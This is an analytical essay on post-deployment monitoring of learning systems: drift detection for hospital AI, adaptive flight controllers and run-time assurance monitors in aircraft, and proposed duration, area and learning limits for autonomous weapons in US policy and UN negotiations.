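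EU medical device law requires manufacturers to monitor their products, but it has no change control plans, which would let manufacturers get planned updates approved in advance. An update may count as a significant change and need a new assessment, so many companies sell a model that never changes. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed adding these plans, and the proposal was still under negotiation in late August 2026. If the AI Act's duties begin before this reform passes, a planned update could be exempt from a new assessment under the Act but still need one under device law.

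Freyer and colleagues, who include an employee of the device maker Philips, support the plans but point out that these cover only changes a company can foresee. This excludes a diagnostic model that keeps learning from new data without a fixed end point. I think this limit is justified for now, because a regulator cannot judge an update in advance if nobody can describe it.

### Tracking inputs and outcomes

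A hospital can detect some kinds of drift within days by tracking the software's inputs, such as patients' ages, the share of missing blood tests or the type of scanner. The hospital doesn't need to know patients' diagnoses to do this, but a change in the inputs may not affect accuracy. It can also track outputs, such as the share of patients who trigger an alert.

A control chart, a method from factory quality control, helps staff distinguish a real change from chance. If a share p of n patients normally trigger an alert, the chart's limits are

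p ± 3√(p(1 − p)/n)

In the eight weeks before the first COVID-19 case, an average of 9.0% of about 10,200 patients in the 24 hospitals triggered an Epic alert each day. That puts the chart's limits at 8.2% and 9.9%, and the share stayed between them in all eight weeks. In the week that began seven days after the first case, the share was 10.6%, above the upper limit, so a chart of all 24 hospitals would have given a warning two weeks before the share reached 21%. One hospital with 400 patients would have much wider limits, 4.7% and 13.3%, and would probably have got the warning a week later.

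A measurement crosses these limits by chance about once in 370 checks. A hospital that checks 100 measurements every week should therefore expect a false warning about every four weeks.

Accuracy takes longer to track because the outcomes arrive late. If software predicts whether a patient will survive for 30 days, the hospital has to wait a month to see whether the prediction was right. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* suggests also checking how well the software predicts five-day survival, as an early warning.

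Detecting a fault takes even longer when there are few alerts. Suppose a hospital gets 40 alerts a week, of which eight are normally correct, and a fault reduces the number of correct alerts to four. On an ordinary control chart, only a week with no correct alerts would cross the lower limit, and that would take about 68 weeks on average. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart instead adds up the weekly shortfalls in correct alerts. If staff subtract two from each week's shortfall, never let the total fall below zero, and investigate when it reaches ten, they will detect the fault in about six weeks.

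### Silent trials

In a silent trial, a new version runs on live patient data but staff don't see its output. *Before Sepsis Strikes*, a review of software that predicts sepsis after surgery, lists what such a trial can test, including whether the data arrive in time, how many alerts staff would receive and how accurate they would be. Tests on old records, where every blood result is already in place, may miss such problems.

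The four health systems that adopted Epic's second version used it for alerts and kept the old version running silently, which allowed a direct comparison. Wong and colleagues would have preferred to run both silently, but the hospitals relied on the alerts for patient care.

### When treatment hides the correct answer

Successful software can appear to fail, because doctors act on its warnings and prevent the outcome it predicted. Imagine 1,000 patients, 100 of whom will develop a complication if nobody treats them. The software flags 150 patients, including 80 of those 100, and doctors treat everyone it flags. The table shows what the hospital's records would contain:

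| | No treatment | Treatment prevents half | Treatment prevents 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complications among the 150 flagged patients | 80 | 40 | 8 |
| Complications among the other 850 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Apparent sensitivity | 80% | 67% | 29% |
| Share of alerts that appear correct | 53% | 27% | 5% |

The software is equally good in every column, but if the hospital judged it by these records, the software would look bad enough to switch off when treatment was most effective. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, demonstrate this effect in simulations with a published hospital model.

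Retraining on these records could do more harm than misjudging the software. In the last column, only 5% of the flagged patients develop the complication, so a model trained on them could learn that such patients are at low risk. Doctors would then get no warning, and if they stopped treating these patients, the complication rate would return to 53%. *The Disconnect Between Development and Intended Use of Clinical Prediction Models* calls this a prediction paradox, in which a prediction changes behaviour and so invalidates itself. An adaptive system could go through this cycle repeatedly without anyone noticing.

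Sepsis records can also make software look better than it is. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered a culture (a laboratory test for infection) and given antibiotics. An alert may prompt a doctor to order both, so a false alarm can look correct. If the software and the doctors both miss a case, it isn't counted as sepsis.

Wong and colleagues found that recorded sepsis rates stayed the same after the new version arrived, which suggests that the switch did not distort the records much. However, the old version was already sending alerts before the switch, so the comparison cannot reveal a distortion that both versions cause.

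One remedy is to withhold alerts for a random group of patients and measure accuracy on them alone. This gives a fair estimate but is hard to justify once doctors rely on the alerts. Ansari and colleagues instead estimate how many complications the extra treatment prevented, and add them back:

sensitivity = 1 − (complications among unflagged patients) / (observed complications + prevented complications)

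In the middle column of the table, this gives 1 − 20/(60 + 40), or 80%, which is correct. The method needs a good estimate of how well the treatment works, and doctors' records may not provide one because sicker patients tend to get more treatment. It also assumes one prediction per patient or hospital stay, so it doesn't suit a sepsis model that produces a new score every 15 minutes.

### How much monitoring hospitals do

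*Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* reports that in 2024, 58.1% of hospitals using machine learning evaluated or monitored it after introducing it. That year, 70.7% checked the accuracy of all or most of their models, up from 62.6% in 2023, and 56.9% checked for bias, up from 45%. The hospitals reported their own practices, and one that checks a model once a year might give the same answer as one that runs a weekly control chart.

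Continuous monitoring is probably much less common. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, a review of the research, concludes that most hospitals that monitor do not check for drift continuously. It also calls 47.4% a majority, which is a reason to treat its summary with some caution.

The regulator is unlikely to notice a gradual decline in accuracy that hospitals miss. *AEGIS* points out that the FDA's adverse event database cannot capture such a decline, because it is not a reportable event. Individual doctors can't easily see it either, because each deals with one alert at a time. Manufacturers are better placed to detect a small change if hospitals share their results, because a chart of many hospitals' results has narrower limits. But a manufacturer may not know that one hospital has bought a new scanner or changed how it orders blood tests,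 so hospitals still need to do some monitoring themselves.

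## Learning software in aircraft and the monitors that limit it

An aircraft needs a working controller until it lands, whereas a hospital can switch off a faulty alert while engineers examine it. Since the early 1960s, engineers have flown self-adjusting controllers, one of which contributed to a pilot's death.

### The X-15 crash of November 1967

The X-15 was a rocket-powered research aircraft that flew at up to Mach 6.7 and climbed almost out of the atmosphere. Its control surfaces had little effect in thin air and a large effect in dense air, so the controller's gain (how strongly it moved the surfaces to correct an error) had to change during each flight. Pilots chose the gain on two of the three aircraft. On the third, the X-15-3, a controller called the MH-96 set it automatically.

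The MH-96 monitored for the oscillations that come before instability. It lowered the gain when they appeared and raised it when they did not, which kept the gain as high as possible throughout the flight. Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky report in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program* that pilots generally rated the X-15-3 at least as highly as the other two aircraft.

*The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, by Barshi, Statler and Orr, reconstructs the 65th flight of the X-15-3, piloted by Major Michael Adams on 15 November 1967. A minute after launch, the motor of a wingtip experiment began arcing, which disturbed the aircraft's electrical system for almost three minutes. Nobody had tested the experiment in flight-like conditions, because managers did not require this for equipment they considered not critical to flight. The aircraft drifted to the right, and Adams seems to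 have misread an instrument that had two display modes. Ground controllers had seen signs of a malfunction but kept telling him that the flight looked good.

The aircraft then went into a spin. Adams came out of it after about half a minute, in an upside-down dive. Seven seconds later, the MH-96 began swinging the control surfaces back and forth at their maximum speed, a fault it was known to develop near maximum gain. The aircraft broke up within 17 seconds. Barshi and colleagues think Adams could probably have prevented the oscillation by disengaging the MH-96 when he took manual control, but he seems to have forgotten to.

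Dydek and colleagues put more of the blame on the controller's design. In 2008 they simulated the flight, treating the electrical fault as an 80% loss of effectiveness in one control surface. The simulated aircraft drifted and spun much as the real one had, and a modern adaptive controller completed the same simulated flight safely. Their conclusion that such a controller would have made every X-15 flight safe goes too far, because they had no recorded data from the crash and had assumed the 80% loss. Barshi and colleagues, who worked from the aircraft's telemetry, think ground control could very likely have saved the flight by calling it off. A better controller might have prevented the final oscillation, but it would not have stopped the pilot from misreading an instrument.

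*A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) reports that no other accident had killed the crew of a vehicle with an adaptive flight controller. Few such vehicles have carried crews, so this is weak evidence of their safety. NASA's *50 Years Later, the X-15 Is Still a Platform for Knowledge* describes an adaptive controller for the agency's Space Launch System rocket that borrows concepts from the X-15.

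### A neural network that learned in flight on an F-15

In 2006 NASA began flight tests of a neural network meant to help pilots control a damaged aircraft. It flew on a heavily modified F-15 fighter and learned during the flight. A conventional program compared the aircraft's response with what the pilot had asked for and corrected the difference. The network looked for patterns in the remaining errors and added its own correction. It did this by continually adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its output, so it did not need information about what had broken.

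To simulate damage, engineers locked one of the two moving surfaces of the horizontal tail. Pulling the stick then raised the nose only half as strongly as expected and also rolled the aircraft. Pilots rated how hard it was to hold a precise position in formation, on a scale where 1 is best and 10 is worst. The roll errors come from a separate turning manoeuvre:

| | No learning | First network | Redesigned network |
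|---|---|---|---|
| Average pilot rating | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| Largest error in roll rate | 14° per second | About the same or worse | 7° per second |

The first network helped with another kind of simulated damage, one that made the aircraft less stable, but with the locked tail surface it tended to make the pilot and aircraft oscillate against each other. Burken, Hanson and colleagues, in *Flight Test Comparison of Different Adaptive Augmentations of Fault Tolerant Control Laws*, traced this to one of the network's inputs, the output of the conventional error correction, which grew with the same errors that drove the learning. Signals also took about a twentieth of a second to travel between the network and the flight computer, so some error always remained when the pilot moved the stick. The weight on that input therefore kept growing, which made the controller more forceful and caused oscillations.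 These produced larger errors, which made the weight grow even faster.

A mathematical proof had guaranteed that the weights and errors would stay within bounds, but an oscillation within those bounds can still make an aircraft hard to fly.

The redesign removed the troublesome input and shrank every weight slightly at each step, so that unneeded weights faded away. It also slowed the learning during violent manoeuvres. For a single input of size B, the learning rate became

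Ĝ = G/(1 + RB²)

where G is the normal rate and R is a constant that engineers choose. If RB² is 3, the network learns at a quarter of its normal speed. The flight results favour the redesign, although Burken and colleagues caution that they had too few pilot ratings to be sure of the averages.

### Catching a bad command before it bends the aircraft

The network ran on a single separate processor, while the main flight controls had four redundant channels. The project's chief engineer, Bosworth, says the learning software had limited authority. The worst case was a "hardover", in which a fault makes the network push a control surface quickly to one extreme and hold it there.

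The original safeguard returned control to the conventional program when a measurement such as acceleration passed a fixed limit. *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test*, by Larson, Burken and colleagues, reports that in a simulated hardover the safeguard acted at 6 g, but momentum carried the aircraft to about 10.5 g. In a sideways test, the acceleration never reached the limit, so the safeguard did not act. The engineers judged both responses unacceptable.

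They kept this safeguard and added a "floating limiter", which monitored the network's commands instead of waiting for the aircraft to respond. It put a slow-moving window around the commands. Inside the window, the network could move a surface as fast as the hardware allowed, but a command that kept pushing in one direction soon reached the edge. The limiter then slowed the command and stopped the learning. If the command stayed at the edge for between a tenth and a quarter of a second, depending on the axis, the conventional program took over. This held the simulated hardover to about 2.3 g.

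To test the limiter, engineers inserted a hardover at every half second of each manoeuvre, which gave 40 simulated failures for a 20-second manoeuvre. With the most severe simulated damage, the limiter occasionally cut off the network within a few hundredths of a second, when the pilot would have needed help most. These false alarms occurred in tests with scripted stick movements, and the engineers avoided them by using recordings of real pilots' movements instead.

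### Machine-learning pilots on the X-62A

The X-62A is a modified F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School uses to test new flight controls. Between December 2022 and September 2023, the Air Force and DARPA used it on 21 flights to test piloting software built with machine learning. Edwards Air Force Base reports that in mock dogfights, the X-62A came within 2,000 feet of a crewed F-16 at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, the two aircraft would have covered the distance between them in 1.1 seconds.

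Engineers retrained the software daily and loaded the new version the next morning, according to Flying's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft*. They sometimes uploaded software during a flight. These updates were still deliberate, unlike the F-15 network's continuous learning. In total, the teams changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software.

They could work this quickly because the aircraft's safety system did not change. The Air Current reports that its "safety trips", which date from the late 1990s, monitor more than 200 limits to keep the aircraft within a safe range. Two pilots were also aboard and could switch the AI off, though they did not need to during the dogfights. The Air Force Research Laboratory says this arrangement lets teams revise the software using flight data and fly it again within hours.

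The flights provide more evidence about the method of testing than about the AI, because evidence about how well the AI flies starts over with each new version, while evidence about the safety trips accumulates with every flight. Even if the software had stayed the same and no pilot had needed to intervene on any of the 21 flights, that would show with 95% confidence only that at least 87% of such flights need no intervention. Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024) reports that the programme's leaders declined to say how often the AI won and said the purpose was to show that such software can be tested safely.

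The flights also differed from simulation in ways that DARPA's programme manager, quoted in The Aviationist's *Artificial Intelligence Successfully Piloted The X-62 VISTA* (2023), called expected and not a major problem. DARPA and the Air Force have moved the work to standard F-16s for follow-up flights, adding automated controls without changing the aircraft's core software.

### How run-time assurance works

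The F-15 and X-62A safeguards are both forms of run-time assurance, which has four parts:

1. **An unverified controller** flies the aircraft. It may be a neural network that nobody can fully analyse.
2. **A monitor** repeatedly compares the aircraft's state with the safety limits.
3. **A verified backup** can bring the aircraft back to safety. It is simple enough for engineers to test thoroughly or prove correct.
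4. **A switching rule** gives control to the backup while there is still time to recover, and says when the main controller may have it back.

The timing is the hardest part to get right. Suppose a drone must stay at least 150 metres above the ground and is descending at speed v. Its backup recovers by pulling up with an acceleration a of 5 metres per second squared. The monitor and controls take τ = 0.5 seconds to react, and the altimeter may read up to e = 10 metres too high. The monitor has to switch at a height of

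h = 150 + e + vτ + v²/(2a)

The third term is the height the drone loses before the backup acts, and the last is the height it loses while pulling up. At three speeds of descent, this gives:

| Speed of descent | Lost before the backup acts | Lost while pulling up | Altimeter allowance | Switch at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s | 2.5 m | 2.5 m | 10 m | 165 m |
| 20 m/s | 10 m | 40 m | 10 m | 210 m |
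| 40 m/s | 20 m | 160 m | 10 m | 340 m |

A monitor that always switched at 210 metres would work at 20 metres per second, but at 40 metres per second the drone could sink to 20 metres before it began to climb. The F-15's fixed acceleration limit failed for a similar reason, because it didn't account for how fast the aircraft's state was changing.

The formula also assumes that the main controller does not speed up the descent in its last half second. If the controller increases the descent rate at 5 metres per second squared, a drone that was descending at 20 metres per second loses another 11 metres, so a monitor that allows for this would switch at about 221 metres.

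The main controller should also get control back only well above the height at which it loses it. If it got control back at 211 metres, it could dive again at once, and the two controllers might swap several times a minute. Requiring the drone to climb to 300 metres first would prevent this.

The international standards body ASTM first published F3269, a standard for this arrangement, in 2017. The standard allows an untrusted complex function as long as the monitor and the recovery function meet a high level of assurance, as Sarathy, Baruah and colleagues explain in *Realizing the Promise of Artificial Intelligence for Unmanned Aircraft Systems*.

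This greatly reduces the testing needed. Suppose the learned controller would break the height limit once in 100 hours, and the monitor and backup fail to prevent it one time in 10,000. The drone then breaks the limit once in a million hours. Showing that directly would take about three million hours of flying without a failure. Showing that the monitor and backup fail less than one time in 10,000 takes about 30,000 simulated emergencies without a failure, which a computer can run in a few days. Checking the learned controller's rate takes only hundreds of hours.

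The calculation is valid only if the simulated emergencies resemble the ones the controller will cause. Retraining the controller may produce new kinds of emergency, so the safeguard's earlier results may no longer fully apply. Proving that the backup can recover from every state the monitor allows would avoid this problem.

### What a monitor cannot secure

A monitor protects only against hazards that engineers have identified and that its sensors can detect. An altimeter measures the distance to the ground below, so the drone could stay above its minimum height and still fly into a radio mast. If the main controller and the monitor use the same faulty altimeter, both will be wrong at the same time, and the multiplication above no longer holds. Engineers look for hazards they have missed by working through how each control action could cause an accident. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis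 of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control System* (2022) applies one such method to a learned flight controller and its monitor.

The backup may also have no safe maneuver available. The drone cannot climb away from the ground if its engine has failed. The F-15's conventional program could still fly the aircraft with a locked tail surface, although less precisely than the redesigned network. On the X-15, Adams had no reliable control while the electrical fault lasted, and no backup source of flight information at high altitude.

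On a long flight, an aircraft can lose safe options as it uses fuel. If a drone's backup plan is to return to base at 30 metres per second, and it has two hours of fuel left, the plan fails if the drone is more than 216 kilometres from base. The monitor has to recalculate this distance throughout the flight, allowing for wind, and turn the drone back before it passes the limit.

Finally, a drone can stay safe without completing its task. Suppose it has to photograph fields from 200 metres, but its learned controller always descends at 20 metres per second. The monitor switches to the backup controller at 210 metres, the backup climbs, and the learned controller then descends again. This cycle keeps the drone above its height limit but also stops it from reaching 200 metres to take a picture. A learned controller that slowed to 5 metres per second could work at 200 metres without triggering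 a takeover.

False alarms cause more trouble on longer missions. If a monitor wrongly takes over once every 100 hours on average, a two-hour flight has a 98% chance of avoiding a false takeover, while a 30-day flight has a chance of about 1 in 1,300. If the backup responds by landing the aircraft, almost no month-long mission will finish.

### TaxiNet and unfamiliar inputs

A height limit is easy to monitor because an altimeter measures height directly, but it is much harder to tell whether a neural network has interpreted an image correctly. Boeing's TaxiNet network has become a common test case for this problem. As an aircraft moves along a runway, TaxiNet uses images from a camera on the wing to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its heading error. A conventional program then uses those estimates to steer.

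If TaxiNet has learned mainly from pictures taken on clear mornings, it may misjudge the line at dusk or mistake a long shadow for paint. A detector of unfamiliar inputs is meant to flag such pictures before the steering program acts on the result. One common type is a second network that learns to compress the training pictures and rebuild them. It rebuilds unfamiliar scenes less accurately than familiar ones, so a large difference between the original and the rebuilt picture suggests that the scene is unfamiliar.

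It is hard to choose how large a difference should count. Suppose the camera takes ten pictures a second and the detector wrongly flags 1% of ordinary ones. A five-minute taxi would produce about 30 false alarms. Acting only after five flagged pictures in a row would remove many of these, but an aircraft moving at 10 metres per second would travel about 5 metres in that time. Neighbouring pictures are also very similar, so false alarms tend to come in runs, and this rule removes fewer of them than it would if they were independent.

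TaxiNet might read the line correctly on an unfamiliar wet runway, but the detector would still stop the aircraft. The network might also misread a worn stretch of line on a familiar runway, and the detector would miss this dangerous error. An independent check, such as comparing the network's estimate with satellite navigation, can catch some of the errors that a detector misses.

*Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Collins and colleagues, 2018) proposes that a system should use a model of itself and a model of its safety limits to check whether it still meets the conditions of its approval. If a sensor that should report 20 times a second reports only 10 times, the system can tell that something is wrong. Fisher and colleagues note that a sensor that reports on time but gives wrong values is often harder to catch. They expect a system to recognise when it may have left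 its approved limits and respond, but not to approve itself again after a change.

### Updating a safety case from operating data

Researchers at NASA's Ames Research Center have used autonomous taxiing to study safety cases that change during operation. Their method uses recent sensor data to estimate the probability that the aircraft will stay close enough to the centre line. If the probability falls too low, the aircraft can slow down or stop. Taxiing suits this method because an aircraft on the ground, unlike one in flight, can usually stop safely.

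Records from many runs can also correct the safety case. Suppose an aircraft completes 2,000 runs and strays too far from the line on four of them. That rate, one in 500, may meet its target. But if all four happened among the 100 runs with a low sun ahead, the rate in those conditions is one in 25. If the low sun had no effect, the chance of all four falling in those 100 runs would be about 1 in 160,000. The operator could immediately ban taxiing towards a low sun and retrain the network later.

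Bakirtzis and colleagues propose building this kind of revision into the approval process. Testing would start in the laboratory and move to real conditions under close control, where testers would deliberately put the system in difficult situations. The system would then enter ordinary use, and people would gradually reduce monitoring as they learned how it behaves. After a bad result at any stage, the system could return to an earlier one.

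More recent frameworks go further, but they remain mostly untested. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) describes a safety case in which each claim can have its own monitor and a minimum level of confidence. If confidence falls below that level, the claim reopens, and engineers decide which proofs or simulations to repeat. The team has built only the part that works before release, which rewrites the argument when certain verification results change. The parts that would respond to operating data and software updates are still proposals.

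Their example is an inspection robot in a nuclear store, which slows down when radiation passes one limit and stops when it passes a higher one. Stopping is easy to verify, but it leaves the robot in dangerous radiation until someone fetches it. Retreating the way it came might be a better fallback, but would be harder to prove safe.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) is a research agenda for extending run-time assurance to robots and vehicles that use large language and vision models. The models would help interpret scenes and draft specifications but would not control the machine directly. Independent tools would check the models' output wherever engineers can define what is correct. The approach has not been tested in flight or on the road, unlike the F-15 limiter and the X-62A's safety trips, which flew on aircraft.

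### What aviation authorities accept

Civil aviation authorities sharply distinguish software that is frozen before flight from software that learns in flight. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published guidance on machine learning in March 2024. It covers systems that assist people or work alongside them, but only if developers train the model beforehand and freeze it for approval. In November 2025, EASA opened a consultation on turning this work into formal rules and guidance.

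In the US, the FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety also distinguishes "learned" AI from "learning" AI. Developers can test learned AI before release and put each new version through the usual safety process. Learning AI would need assurance that continues while it operates. The FAA plans to start with lower-risk uses and gain experience from them. The roadmap does not give developers a complete method for getting either kind approved.

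Even frozen networks do not fit existing rules well. DO-178C, the main software standard for civil aircraft, depends on written requirements that developers can test. Sarathy and colleagues explain that a network's behaviour comes largely from its training data, which makes it hard to write requirements for that behaviour or show that it will stay within acceptable bounds. The AIAA advises weighing the benefits of machine learning against the difficulty of verifying and maintaining it.

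Freezing the software lets the authority test the same version that will fly. If the software keeps learning in flight, two identical aircraft may behave differently a month after leaving the factory, and investigators may struggle to reproduce a fault. The learning itself can also create danger, as the first F-15 network showed.

The case for learning software is strongest in events nobody planned for. Engineers cannot prepare a frozen controller for every way an aircraft might be damaged, and the redesigned F-15 network halved the largest roll error without information about what had failed. Sarathy and colleagues, two of whom work for the aircraft maker Northrop Grumman, argue that run-time assurance offers a route to approval because it limits what the aircraft can do without requiring the learning to be predictable. They also cite a US National Academies recommendation that authorities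 allow drone operations that reduce society's total risk, even if those operations add new risks in the air.

The total-risk argument supports some uses much better than others. A learning drone that finds lost hikers may save more people than it endangers, but the possible gain is smaller for an airliner with an excellent safety record. A run-time monitor also needs a working backup, and severe damage may leave the aircraft without one just when learning could help most. Until someone solves that problem, it seems reasonable for authorities to approve frozen software first and to allow learning in flight only as a small correction to a controller that can fly without it.

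Retraining on the ground, as the X-62A teams did every night, gives some of the benefit of learning while people still check each change. This is harder for an aircraft that stays up for weeks. Its operators could send a new version by radio, but the aircraft would need to keep the old version aboard and switch back to it without help if the new one failed.

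## Limits on duration, area and learning in autonomous weapons

No instrument can measure whether a ship is a lawful target the way an altimeter measures height, and nobody can undo a missile strike on the wrong ship. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and many governments therefore want to limit how long a weapon may search on its own during each mission, how large an area it may search, which targets it may search for, and how many times it may attack.

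*Rolling text* (2025), a draft from the UN expert group GGE on LAWS, covers weapons that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator stepping in. A person may still set the type of target beforehand.

### What a commander has to judge before launch

The laws of war allow attacks only on military targets. They also forbid an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the anticipated military advantage. The words "expected" and "anticipated" mean that the commander has to make this judgment before the attack. A commander who aims a missile at one particular ship knows the target, and the flight takes minutes. With an autonomous weapon, the commander knows only what kind of ship it will look for, where, and for how long. Even if the weapon is technically predictable and recognises warships as well as it did in testing, the commander cannot say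 which ship it will attack or what will be next to that ship at the time.

Suppose a weapon searches a ten-kilometre square of open sea for a certain class of missile boat, and a patrol aircraft has just found no other vessels nearby. A civilian ship at 20 knots covers 6.2 kilometres in ten minutes. If the aircraft saw nothing within that distance of the square, no ship of that speed can enter before the search ends. Now suppose the same weapon patrols for a week near a port that 60 civilian vessels pass each day. The table assumes that it mistakes one civilian vessel in 10,000 for its target, and that the aircraft had a 1% chance of missing a vessel in the open sea:

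| | Ten-minute search of open sea | Week-long patrol near a port |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from which a 20-knot ship could arrive | 6.2 km | 6,200 km |
| Civilian vessels the weapon meets, on average | 0.01 | 420 |
| Chance of attacking at least one | 1 in a million | 4% |

To make the patrol as safe as the search, the weapon would have to misidentify fewer than one civilian vessel in 420 million. Showing this would take about 1.3 billion test encounters without a mistake, according to the 3/T bound.

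An attack could be unlawful even if the weapon recognises its target correctly. On day four, the missile boat may be tied up beside a ferry, its crew may have surrendered, or a ceasefire may have begun. The commander could not have known any of this at launch.

### The Red Cross position

In 2021 the ICRC recommended that states prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, as well as unpredictable ones, meaning those whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. For other autonomous weapons, it proposed limits on the types of target and on the duration, area and scale of use. It also proposed keeping these weapons away from places where civilians are present and requiring that people supervise them and be able to switch them off.

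The ICRC proposed no maximum number of hours or square kilometres because the right limit depends on the surroundings. If traffic is spread evenly, the number of civilian vessels a weapon encounters is roughly proportional to both area and time, so halving both cuts the number to about a quarter. A time limit also helps contain faults that grow with running time, such as the Patriot's clock error.

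A cap on the number of attacks limits how many times a weapon can repeat the same mistake. If a weapon's software always mistakes one model of fishing boat for a missile boat, a weapon with 20 missiles can make that mistake 20 times unless its attacks are capped.

Engineers can fairly easily build a reliable timer to enforce a duration limit, but an area limit depends on accurate position data, and armies often jam satellite navigation. If the weapon's backup navigation drifts by a kilometre an hour, its position estimate will be off by about 170 metres after ten minutes and 168 kilometres after a week. A weapon on a long patrol therefore needs some other way to fix its position, or it may leave its permitted area without detecting it.

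Weapons law has used time limits before. Since 1907 a treaty has required drifting contact mines to become harmless within an hour after the people who laid them lose control of them. Under rules adopted in 1996, at least 90% of anti-personnel mines scattered from aircraft or artillery must destroy themselves within 30 days, and no more than one in 1,000 may still work after 120 days. A manufacturer can test whether mines meet the 120-day limit. If 3,000 mines all become harmless by then, that shows with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in 1,000. Nobody has proposed a comparable number for autonomous weapons. Setting one would be harder because the danger depends on who is nearby as well as on the weapon.

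### The case against fixed limits

Opponents of new limits argue that existing law already covers the problem. That law forbids attacks that a commander cannot direct at a military target or whose effects the commander cannot limit as it requires. A commander who sends a poorly understood weapon to a busy port for a week may therefore be breaking the law. On this view, states need to test their weapons properly, train the people who use them and punish commanders who misuse them. Russia took this position at a September 2026 meeting, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, saying that it saw no convincing argument for additional restrictions and wanted each state to choose its own methods of human control.

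Fixed limits could also make some attacks worse. Suppose a weapon finds a rocket launcher parked next to a bus. If it has to finish within ten minutes, it must either attack beside the bus or give up, in which case the army may shell the whole area instead. A weapon that can stay for six hours can wait for the bus to leave. Warship crews may also need to keep defensive guns ready to fire automatically at incoming missiles for weeks, so a strict limit on running time could leave the ship undefended.

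These are good arguments against setting one limit for every weapon, since a week in an empty stretch of ocean may well be safer than ten minutes over a market. But the ICRC is not asking for one limit, and these are weaker arguments against having any new rules.

Testing gives less assurance for autonomous weapons than for self-driving cars. Waymo gets evidence from millions of miles of ordinary driving every month, while a weapon may attack only a few times in its service life. An enemy who learns how the weapon recognises targets can disguise them, so the tests soon no longer represent real conditions. A commander can be punished only after the harm, and this usually requires showing that they knew or should have known of the risk, which gets harder as the mission gets longer and its surroundings more complicated.

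As a reasonable compromise, the commander could set a limit for each mission and renew it only after reassessing the situation. If the commander renewed the port patrol every morning, the weapon would still meet about 420 civilian vessels in the week. The 4% risk would fall only if the commander acted on new information, such as by recalling the weapon when a fishing fleet arrived. The warship's guns could stay on under the same rule, with the crew checking the traffic at the start of each watch.

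### The US directive on autonomous weapons

The US Department of Defense already has a similar policy, Directive 3000.09, which it issued in 2012 and rewrote in January 2023. The directive requires that weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires testers to show that a weapon works as expected in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts and uses countermeasures.

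The directive also requires the weapon to complete its engagements within a time and area that match the commander's intentions. If it cannot, it must stop the engagement or get operator input before continuing. The directive sets no maximum, so one commander can allow ten minutes and another a week.

When a system changes after its first operational tests, engineers have to check that its safety features still work and test any new way of operating, including one that results from machine learning. A weapon that keeps learning on patrol cannot easily return for testing after each change. In practice, this requirement favours systems that do not learn during operation, as European aviation guidance does.

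In June 2026 President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11* (2026) gave the department 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive, and required it to review the directive every year after that to keep up with AI. China's Xinhua news agency reported in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (谭, 2026) that the US government had not published a new version by late September.

A week after the order, US senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary, worried that a rapid update might shorten testing, speed up deployment or reduce commanders' ability to use their own judgment. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argues for a more modest revision of the directive's definitions. An annual review could also make the rules stricter, for instance by adding tests for new kinds of AI.

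### The UN draft on prediction, time and learning

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose separate protocols restrict particular weapons, such as mines and blinding lasers. The treaty's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. In 2023 they asked an expert group to draft elements of a possible agreement, without settling whether it would be legally binding.

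By December 2025 the group had provisional agreement on wording that dealt directly with predictability:

| Subject | What the December 2025 draft provided |
|---|---|
| Predictability | A ban on using a weapon if its effects in an attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law requires |
| Duration and area | States should make sure that those responsible can anticipate and control the effects, including by limiting target types, duration, area and the number of engagements |
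| Learning | States should make sure that a weapon cannot significantly change its mission parameters without a person, including through real-time machine learning |
| Testing | States should test and evaluate weapons, including with realistic simulations of their use |
| Later changes | States should review changes that significantly affect how a weapon chooses and attacks targets |

Only the first of these is a prohibition, and it depends on what existing law already requires. The limits on duration and area also had a precedent in the group's 2023 report, which called on states to limit target types and the duration and scope of operations, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*.

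The wording on learning leaves a gap. A weapon's mission parameters might allow it to attack missile boats of one class in one area until Friday. If it retunes its recogniser every night, it may begin to classify some fishing boats as missile boats, even though those parameters stay the same. A state could then argue that the mission had not changed, although the weapon was attacking different vessels. A ban on any learning that affects target recognition during a mission would close this gap.

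The group also had to decide which weapons its definition should cover. According to a United Nations transcript, the chair explained on the last day of the group's work that the definition depends on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended. It would cover a weapon sent to find any boat of a certain class. Attacks on a particular formation that planners had identified would be treated differently, presumably because people would already have chosen the targets.

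### How the September 2026 text lost its safeguards

The group's final session ran from 31 August to 4 September 2026. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) contains a transcript of the discussions. On the Thursday, the chair circulated a shorter draft. He had removed a paragraph on manufacturing and related matters because countries could not agree on how binding its wording should be. He had also replaced a requirement that people understand something about these weapons with a requirement that it "can be understood", because actual understanding is difficult to ensure.

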